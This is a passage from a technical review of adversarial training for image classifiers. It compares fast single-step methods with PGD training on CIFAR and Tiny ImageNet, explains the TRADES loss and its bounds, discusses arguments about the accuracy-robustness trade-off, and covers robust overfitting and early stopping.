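LIET uses a plain grey image to try to remove this information during training. The image contains no object, so if the network labels it a cat after a perturbation is added, that label must have come from the perturbation.

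### The benchmark on CIFAR-10

Pan and Yao put 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training into one program. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant of it on Tiny ImageNet. They trained for 100 epochs without extra data, repeated each run with three random seeds, and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. The fast methods all used weight averaging and heavy label smoothing.

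These are the CIFAR-10 results for the methods described so far, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start (FGSM-RS) | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 |
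| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |

N-FGSM is as robust as GradAlign and takes about a third of the time, as de Jorge and colleagues claimed. It is also 4.7 points more robust than the random start and much more consistent, with only a very small change in method and practically the same computation. FGSM-PGI, LIET and NuAT are about two points more robust than N-FGSM but take 34% to 51% longer.

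ELLE's mean of 32.46% includes a failed run. The standard deviation is 25.27, and two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce both figures. If that run was also the outlier under the other attacks, it scored about 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50, so choosing the checkpoint by PGD-10 would have given almost no sign of the failure. Even the two good runs were no better than N-FGSM, which is a third faster.

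For other methods, the choice of checkpoint hides collapses in a different way. Plain FGSM usually ends training with zero robustness, yet it scores 37.28% in the benchmark, presumably because the chosen checkpoints predate the collapse. The scores show how good a network each method can produce at some point in training, not whether it can train to the end without collapsing.

### Which PGD result to compare with

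The benchmark lists PGD twice, with and without weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods score higher than PGD without weight averaging, but none scores higher than PGD with it.

The second comparison is the fair one because the fast methods also used averaging. Averaging raised PGD's accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2 points and its training time by 1%. Comparing the fast methods with PGD without averaging therefore makes the single-step attack look responsible for a gain that may come from averaging. Pan and Yao write that averaging gives no method an advantage because they applied it to all of them, but they also report PGD without it.

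The result in that row is also low for PGD without averaging. You and Lee reached 48.33% with PGD-10 on the same type of network, and Jia, Chen and colleagues reached 48.93%. Both groups cut the learning rate in steps, while Pan and Yao used a one-cycle schedule, which may explain some of the difference. The best fast methods roughly match either of these PGD results.

LIET comes within half a point of averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the time. This doesn't support the claim that fast methods beat PGD, but it is a useful saving and a considerable improvement on 2020, when single-step training was more than four points behind PGD.

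The ranking also depends on the attack used for testing. Under PGD-50, the single-step method LIET scores 55.97% and averaged PGD scores 54.17%. Under AutoAttack, LIET's score drops by six points and averaged PGD's by less than four, which puts averaged PGD ahead.

Jia, Chen and colleagues also compared their method, FGSM-LAW, with PGD under unequal conditions. FGSM-LAW reached 49.22%, slightly more than PGD, but it used weight averaging and an extra form of data augmentation. Their comparison includes no PGD run with either.

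Averaging does not automatically help every fast method. When Jia, Chen and colleagues added ordinary averaging to random-start training that collapsed, the final score was still zero. They then skipped updates to the average when the attack was weak, as indicated by a high ratio of accuracy on attacked training images to accuracy on clean ones. With this rule, the averaged network finished at 46.53%. The rule keeps bad weights out of the average, whereas Pan's reset uses the average to replace weights that have already gone bad.

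### CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

The methods rank differently on datasets with more classes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, again from Pan and Yao. GAT is an older method that resembles NuAT but penalizes the plain squared difference in outputs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
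| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| GAT | 49.15% | 22.06% | 11.33% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

NuAT is the best of the 19 fast methods on CIFAR-10 and the worst on both other datasets, where even plain FGSM does better. Pan and Yao write that the rankings are broadly preserved across datasets. This is true of N-FGSM, FGSM-PGI and LIET but not of NuAT, so a method chosen from the CIFAR-10 results alone may do badly on other datasets.

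The failure probably isn't caused by a mistake in their version of NuAT, because two other groups saw it too. On CIFAR-100, Jia, Chen and colleagues measured 11.55% for NuAT and 25.58% for PGD, and You and Lee measured 18.79% and 24.22%.

One possible cause is the size of the penalty. For a given total squared change, the nuclear norm can be up to about three times as large with 100 classes as with 10, because the matrix has more columns. A penalty strength that suits CIFAR-10 could therefore be wrong for CIFAR-100. This wouldn't explain GAT's decline, because its penalty is a sum of squares, which doesn't depend on the number of columns in this way. GAT kept a high clean accuracy of 57.33% on Tiny ImageNet, which suggests its penalty was too weak there.

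LIET on Tiny ImageNet is the only case in the benchmark where a fast method scores higher than averaged PGD. The difference is 0.11 points, and the standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.16, so it is best read as a tie. LIET took 11,463 seconds and PGD took 28,573.

On this dataset, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD, and was less robust than N-FGSM, which took 8,163 seconds. ELLE was stable, with 18.81%, but took more than twice as long as N-FGSM to get the same result.

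### How far the results reach

FGSM-UAP starts its attack from a small set of perturbations that each work on many images, which avoids storing one per image. Chao Pan is the first author of the FGSM-UAP and LIET papers and of the benchmark. Pan and Yao rewrote every method for the benchmark, and people generally know how to tune their own methods better than other people's.

There is no sign that this helped FGSM-UAP. It scored slightly below FGSM-PGI on all three datasets, and You and Lee found the same order on CIFAR-10. LIET is harder to judge because neither of the other two comparisons includes it. It leads FGSM-PGI by 0.10 points on CIFAR-10 and about a third of a point on the other datasets, which tuning could explain. Its lower memory use is a clearer advantage. It used 4.61 GB on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 18.57 GB.

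All the benchmark's runs used a budget of 8/255, although collapse is more likely at larger budgets. De Jorge and colleagues found that PGD-10's lead over single-step methods grows with the budget. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss of clean accuracy also grows with the budget. You and Lee instead report N-FGSM ten points ahead of PGD in robustness at 16/255, but this comes from the same set of results as their unexplained N-FGSM score.

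The networks were also small. Two of the other comparisons include a Wide ResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many weights as the 18-layer ResNet. These are their AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Jia, Chen and colleagues, small | Jia, Chen and colleagues, wide | You and Lee, small | You and Lee, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 42.63% | 45.7% | 45.75% | 48.27% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.00% | 50.11% | 48.41% | 48.59% |
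| NuAT | 48.70% | 50.06% | 47.70% | 49.90% |
| PGD | 48.93% | 51.67% | 48.33% | 49.80% |

FGSM-PGI matches PGD on the small network in both studies but trails it on the wide network, by 1.6 points in one study and 1.2 in the other. NuAT trails PGD on the wide network by 1.6 points in the first study but matches it in the second.

In the first study, training the wide network took 31.9 hours with PGD and 8.3 hours with FGSM-PGI. A single-step method can therefore still be worth using on a larger network for the time it saves, even if it is no longer as robust. But equal robustness on an 18-layer network is not enough reason to expect the same on the much larger networks used to set robustness records.

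## TRADES and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness

The fast methods aim to match PGD training at a lower cost. TRADES aims to improve on it by changing the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the fact that adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on clean images. They looked for a loss with a setting that controls how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. (This is a different group from the one that developed YOPO.)

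### Natural, boundary and robust error

A network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly and change its answer under attack. Zhang and colleagues call the share of images in the first group the natural error. The share in the second group is the boundary error, because these images lie within ε of the network's decision boundary. No image is in both groups, and together they contain every failure, so

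$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Boundary error is therefore clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. A network with 87% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy has a natural error of 13%, a boundary error of 41% and a robust error of 54%. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so measured boundary error is a lower bound.

A toy example shows how the two parts can conflict. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive on consecutive intervals of width ε. With ε = 0.1, there are ten intervals.

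| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the labels exactly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The first classifier labels every clean input correctly, but every input is within 0.1 of an interval with the other label, so an attacker can always change the answer. The second classifier is useless, although an attacker can never change its answer.

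In the example, if the attacker moves an input from 0.05 to 0.15, the correct label changes too, yet the definition counts the classifier's new answer as an error. By contrast, changing a photograph of a cat by 8 brightness levels does not turn it into a photograph of a dog. So the example shows that the two errors can conflict in principle, but it gives little reason to think they must conflict for images.

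### A bound on the robust error

Training can't minimize these errors directly because each image counts as either right or wrong. A small change in the weights usually leaves the errors the same, so there is no useful gradient. The standard solution is to minimize a surrogate, a smoother loss that is large when the network is wrong.

The theory covers binary classification. The network outputs one number, f(X), whose sign is its prediction. The label Y is −1 or +1, so f(X)Y is positive when the prediction is correct. One possible surrogate is the logistic loss, φ(a) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is at least 1 whenever a is zero or negative.

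Zhang and colleagues bound the two parts of the robust error separately, using an older result from statistics for the natural error. Let R_nat(f) be the natural error of a classifier f and R_φ(f) its average surrogate loss, and let R*_nat and R*_φ be the lowest values any classifier can reach. For suitable surrogates φ, R_nat(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ), where the function ψ depends only on φ.

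For boundary error, they note that an attack changes the prediction only if f(X) and f(X′) have opposite signs, where X′ is the attacked input. Their product is then negative, and φ of the product is at least 1. Dividing the product by a positive number λ leaves its sign alone. The average of φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ) at the worst allowed X′ is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. Adding the two bounds gives

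$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big).$$

The second term doesn't contain the label Y. It depends only on whether the network gives the same answer before and after the attack.

Zhang and colleagues call this bound tight because, for any value of the left-hand side between 0 and 1, they can construct a data distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the two sides are almost equal. No tighter bound can therefore hold for every distribution and classifier. This result doesn't show how close the bound is for a particular network on CIFAR-10.

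The tightness proof for the TRADES bound also uses a quite special construction, with only two inputs and a classifier that labels both negative. No attack can change the classifier's answer, so its boundary error is zero. The proof therefore shows that the older, natural-error part of the bound can't be improved, but it doesn't show how loose the new penalty is.

They also checked the bound on a real task, telling 1s from 3s in MNIST. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

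### From the bound to the training loss

The TRADES loss differs from the bound because Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ and add the two terms directly. They explain in a footnote that this makes the method simpler to implement, and that they rely on λ to make up for the missing function.

The effect of dropping ψ⁻¹ depends on the surrogate loss. For the hinge loss, max(1 − a, 0), ψ⁻¹ leaves its input unchanged, so dropping it has no effect. For the logistic loss, an excess loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of about 17%, eight times as large. This ratio changes with the size of the loss, so no fixed λ can reproduce the effect of ψ⁻¹. The theorem therefore motivates the form of the loss, but researchers have to find the right weight by experiment.

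Real datasets also have more than two classes. Zhang and colleagues replace φ with cross-entropy and move 1/λ outside it, where it becomes an ordinary weight, usually written β. They call this extension a heuristic, since their theorem doesn't cover it. In the form that most later work uses, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

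CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities for the attacked image are from those for the clean image. It is zero if they are equal.

Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the first class is correct, and an attack changes the probabilities to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The clean loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and the divergence is 0.21. With β = 1 the total loss is 0.57, and with β = 6 it is 1.61. PGD training would use only the attacked prediction, for a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.92.

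For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Run the clean images through the network and store the predictions.
2. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each image.
3. Take K sign steps that increase the divergence between the stored prediction and the prediction for the changed image, clipping to the budget after each step.
4. Compute both terms of the loss and update the weights.

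The noise in step 2 is necessary because the divergence has its minimum value, zero, at the clean image. The gradient there is therefore also zero, so without the noise the attack would have no direction to follow.

The attack in PGD training searches for the image that the network is least likely to label correctly. The TRADES attack doesn't use the label and searches for the image that changes the network's prediction the most. These goals are similar if the network classifies the clean image correctly. If it doesn't, they can be opposites, because the largest change may be towards the correct class. The penalty then discourages that change, and only the clean term pushes the network to correct the mistake.

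In 2018, a year before TRADES, a method called adversarial logit pairing already penalized the distance between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked images. Its attack tried to increase the loss on the true label, while the TRADES attack tries to increase the same difference between predictions that training penalizes.

TRADES doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, so any gain from TRADES itself has to come from its objective. With ten attack steps, it needs 12 passes, ten for the attack and two for training on the clean and the attacked images, while PGD-10 needs 11. Zhang and colleagues point to free training and YOPO as ways to speed it up.

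### What a larger β costs

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked each network with PGD-20. Subtracting their accuracies gives the errors for five of these values:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 8.69% | 64.78% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 12.99% | 42.33% |
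| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 14.78% | 37.00% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 17.10% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 18.28% | 31.08% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts boundary error by 22 points and adds four points of natural error. Raising it from 4 to 5 cuts boundary error by 1.6 points and adds 1.2 points of natural error. Robust accuracy improves only as long as boundary error falls by more than natural error rises, so there was little left to gain by β = 5.

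On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the trade-off was much smaller. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 cut the boundary error from 8.3% to 3.5% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is easier.

The trade-off also depends on the network. With β = 1, a Wide ResNet-34-10 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, both higher than the small network's results. A larger network can thus improve both accuracies, which a change in β cannot do. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, treat the whole trade-off curve as a property of the architecture and propose using it to choose between architectures.

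### Ten points more robust than the 2017 network

The main results of Zhang and colleagues come from the wide network, which they compared with the figures for the network of Mądry and colleagues:

| Training | Clean | Robust (PGD-20) | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% | 40.26% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 28.31% |

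Compared with PGD training, TRADES with β = 6 gained almost ten points of robust accuracy and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. With β = 1, it was slightly better than PGD training on both measures. The TRADES networks also passed some basic checks for masked gradients. Using 1,000 attack steps instead of 20 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. Attacks computed on a PGD-trained network left the β = 1 network with 70.14% accuracy, so they were much weaker than attacks computed on the network itself, as expected when gradients aren't masked.

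The comparison overstates the advantage of TRADES, because PGD training could do much better than it did in 2017. With the cyclic learning rate of Wong and colleagues, an 18-layer ResNet trained with PGD-7 reached 82.46% clean and 50.69% robust accuracy. TRADES with β = 5 did no better on a network of the same depth, even though it was tested against a weaker attack. A better training schedule therefore helped about as much as the new loss. Other researchers found in 2020 that stopping PGD training early removes the advantage of TRADES.

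Zhang and colleagues also have a result that doesn't depend on their choice of baseline. They used TRADES to win the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, which received about 2,000 submissions. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, and attackers saw only the label that each network returned. A network's score was the average size of the smallest change that fooled it, measured by the ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the summed squared changes). Their entry scored 11.41% higher than the runner-up.

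The contest result is stronger evidence of robustness than the paper's own tests because outsiders carried out the attacks. But it shows less clearly how much the loss contributed, since contest entries can also differ in their networks, training data and tuning.

### When TRADES masks its gradients

Later researchers abandoned adversarial logit pairing because it could mask gradients, and TRADES has a similar penalty. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it sometimes has the same problem. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed, and got two very different outcomes:

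| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Someone who tested only clean accuracy and PGD-10 would choose the second network, which is about half as robust as the first. The gradient-free Square Attack caused far more errors than PGD did, which is a clear sign of masked gradients.

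Li and colleagues called a run unstable if accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks at each setting, with a learning rate of 0.1, and counted the unstable ones:

| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

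With batches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 prevented the problem at β = 3 but not at β = 1. The setting used for the main 2019 result, β = 6, is therefore nearly safe, but lowering β to keep more clean accuracy carries a real risk.

Even with β = 1, training doesn't always fail. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-100 network this way and measured 28.93% accuracy under PGD-20 and 23.22% under AutoAttack. The gap is less than six points, which is too small to count as unstable by this rule. Other training settings evidently matter, and the problem is less common on CIFAR-10.

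Li and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty. The attack is designed to increase the difference between two predictions, and training is designed to reduce it, which it can do by masking the gradients instead of making the network robust. When one run became unstable, around epoch 102, the gradient of the penalty spiked in several batches while the gradient of the clean loss stayed fairly steady. In some epochs the network classified attacked training images better than clean ones, as networks do after catastrophic overfitting.

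Gradient masking can still occur in TRADES, even though its attack takes several steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Some runs recovered without intervention, as in single-step training, and Li and colleagues based a remedy on this recovery. They calculate how much further the attack could raise the loss if the loss were linear around the point where the attack stopped. When this value is too high, they add random noise to the training images.

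### The case for an inherent trade-off

TRADES lets researchers choose a balance between accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't establish that one must be traded for the other. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the trade-off might be unavoidable, however much data is available. They constructed a two-class problem in which it is certain.

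Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is −1 or +1 and equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the d weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a tiny amount η towards the label. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the average of all d has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time.

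Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This barely affects the strong feature, but it moves the average of the weak ones from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, so the classifier is right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this choice. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of clean inputs, and a classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of these wrong. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks just like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is misleading. To label the attacked input correctly, the classifier must give the label that would be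 wrong for the clean one, which it does at most a fifth of the time. The strong feature is correct in 95% of inputs, and a fifth of 95% gives the 19% limit.

This proof is sound, but it concerns an invented distribution and does not show that images resemble it. Tsipras and colleagues found some resemblance in linear classifiers trained on MNIST, where ordinary training gave weight to weakly predictive pixels and adversarial training did not.

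### Are real image classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, including TRADES first author Hongyang Zhang, argued that the trade-off is not inherent for images. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier can exist if images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, because no attacked image can then be within ε of images from two classes.

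They measured the distance from each image to the nearest one of another class. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest pair differs by 0.212 in some colour value, or 54 brightness levels. A perturbation budget of 8 levels requires a gap of only 16 to keep the classes separate. In SVHN the smallest distance was 24 levels, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

They then proved that this separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose a classifier can compare its input with every possible image of each class, and picks the class of the nearest one. If the classes are at least 54 levels apart, an attack that changes an image by up to 8 levels leaves it at most 8 from its own class and at least 46 from any other, so the classifier is always right. A real classifier has only its training images to learn from. A new photograph of a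 cat may be far from all the training images of cats, and the proof gives no method for labelling it.

The measurement is also limited because images of different classes in a finite sample can be far apart even if the underlying classes overlap. The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues invented would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, any two inputs almost certainly differ by more than 2 in at least one of them, over thirty times the budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier on that distribution is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about unseen images requires assuming that the datasets represent the full distribution, and this example shows that separation in a sample does not support the conclusion without that assumption.

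Human vision is a simpler argument that such a classifier exists, since changes of a few brightness levels don't affect what people see. Tsipras and colleagues replied that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, perhaps because they use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier could match people but would have to give up the last few points of clean accuracy.

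### Too little data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation of the trade-off that holds even if a perfect classifier exists. Adversarial training adds correctly labeled examples to the training set, and they showed that such examples can make a model worse when there are too few of them.

In the simplest case, a linear model has three coefficients, and several choices of them fit the training data exactly. The training method picks the choice whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the true coefficients are (4, 0, 1). A first training example determines the third coefficient, so the method picks (0, 0, 1). A second example, also correct, shows only that the first two coefficients add up to 4, and the method splits this evenly to get (2, 2, 1). The first coefficient is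 now closer to the truth, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the second input varies much more than the first, with a mean square of 10 rather than 1, the average squared error rises from 16 to 44. One more suitable example would make all three coefficients correct.

If this is what happens in neural networks, the trade-off should shrink with more data. In Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the labelled set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had instead found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy with few examples, mainly on MNIST, and hurt it with many. Both findings could be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which the gap first grows and then shrinks.

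They also tested a remedy, robust self-training, which other groups had introduced to improve robustness. It first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled ones. It then trains a new network adversarially on both sets. For linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that this removes the trade-off completely. On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images and a Wide ResNet-28-10, and measured robustness with a 20-step attack:

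| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, with unlabelled images | Robust, with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both accuracies for both methods. Ordinary training benefits from them too, so the trade-off is best measured by the gap in clean accuracy within each set of columns. That gap fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Adding ten extra images for every labelled one therefore closed about 40% of the gap. This supports the idea that a shortage of data causes much of the trade-off, but it doesn't show whether more data would remove the rest. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the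 amount of training data.

The effect of robust training on clean accuracy also depends on the type of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to resist rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robustness to such changes probably helps with ordinary photographs, which vary in the same way.

### Training two networks and averaging them

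*Generalist++* is a recent attempt to reduce the trade-off without extra data. Wang and colleagues train two copies of a network, one on clean images and one on adversarial examples. A third copy keeps a running average of the weights of both. After 75 of the 120 epochs, the program starts resetting the two copies to this average at regular intervals, and the average is the final network. With PGD-10 this adds only one pass per batch to the usual 11. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

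| Training | Small: clean | Small: AutoAttack | Wide: clean | Wide: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88% | 40.32% | 87.20% | 49.81% |
| Two copies, averaged | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

The new method has the best result in every column, but the PGD baseline was probably trained without weight averaging, since its 44.37% on the small network, an 18-layer ResNet, almost exactly matches Pan and Yao's result for PGD without it. Compared with Pan and Yao's PGD network with averaging, the new network is 6.7 points more accurate on clean images but 4.4 points less robust, so its balance of accuracy and robustness is different but not clearly better.

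The result for the wide network is more convincing. Its robust accuracy of 52.91% is slightly above the 51.67% that Jia, Chen and colleagues measured for PGD training on a similar network, and its clean accuracy is 91%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the gains over PGD were small. The accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet rose from 64.02% to 65.48% on clean images and from 34.96% to 35.88% under AutoAttack.

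## Robust overfitting and the discovery that stopping early matches newer methods

Most of TRADES's ten-point advantage over PGD training came from comparing it with a PGD-trained network that had trained for too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), who also revived single-step training, tracked the robustness of PGD-trained networks throughout training. Their CIFAR-10 network was most robust about halfway through the run and then became steadily less robust. They called this decline robust overfitting and found that keeping the best checkpoint made plain PGD training as robust as TRADES.

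### The learning curve

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide network, a ten-step attack and 200 epochs of training. The learning rate began at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs. The network kept getting better at classifying attacked training images throughout.

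Clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training, so a researcher tracking only training loss and clean accuracy would not have noticed the robust overfitting.

In ordinary training, a network can usually fit its training images almost perfectly without getting worse on new ones, so the normal practice is to train for as long as possible. Researchers had followed the same practice in adversarial training.

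The timing suggests that the learning rate cut is related to the decline, so Rice and colleagues tried four schedules that lower the rate more smoothly. All four still led to overfitting, and none produced a checkpoint as good as the best one from the abrupt cut. Moving the cut to an earlier epoch didn't help either. On an 18-layer ResNet, a cut at epoch 100 gave a best robust error of 46.7%, and cuts between epochs 60 and 90 gave 46.9% to 47.4%. The abrupt cut therefore seems to produce both the most robust network and the overfitting that soon follows.

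### Other datasets

The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. "Best" here means the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
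| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On SVHN, the decline started before the first learning-rate cut, probably because the rate began at only 0.01. Networks trained against ℓ₂ attacks declined too, though by less on CIFAR-10, where robust error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%.

ImageNet has by far the largest increase in robust error, but it is the least clear case. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that other researchers had released. This first lowered robust error from 66.4% to 62.7% and later raised it to 85.5%. Clean error also rose by 13.5 points, which did not happen on the other three datasets, and both errors fluctuated widely in the last epochs. The network was getting worse at recognizing images in general, so robust overfitting probably doesn't account for all of the 22.8-point increase in robust error.

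These errors come from PGD attacks, which can miss some weaknesses, but the decline also appears under AutoAttack, a stronger test. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) used AutoAttack on an 18-layer ResNet and found that robust accuracy fell from 47.35% to 41.42% on CIFAR-10, from 24.79% to 19.75% on CIFAR-100 and from 47.83% to 39.77% on SVHN.

### How it differs from a sudden collapse

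*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes robust overfitting, which is gradual, from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's robustness abruptly falls from its peak to nearly zero.

Single-step training can suffer from both catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues ran it for 200 epochs with a random start and the recommended step of 10/255, it eventually collapsed. With a step of 7/255 it did not collapse, but robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

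A 50-epoch run with a cyclic learning rate ended at 53.2%, about as good as the best checkpoint of the long run. The short schedules that Wong and colleagues introduced to save time can therefore also avoid robust overfitting, but the number of epochs matters, because the network was less robust after too few and overfitted after too many.

### The comparison with TRADES

The published TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, close to when robustness peaks. The PGD network of Mądry and colleagues was trained without early stopping. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared a TRADES network near its peak robustness with a PGD network trained well past its peak.

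Rice and colleagues tested the best checkpoint from their own PGD run with the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used. They also ran the TRADES program for the full 200 epochs. The table gives robust test errors under the 20-step attack and under Rice and colleagues' own ten-step attack, which was slightly stronger.

| Training | Checkpoint | TRADES test attack | Attack of Rice and colleagues |
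|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, published result | Early | 43.4% | – |
| TRADES, repeated | Best | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| TRADES, repeated | Final | – | 50.6% |
| PGD | Best | 42.3% | 43.2% |
| PGD | Final | – | 51.4% |

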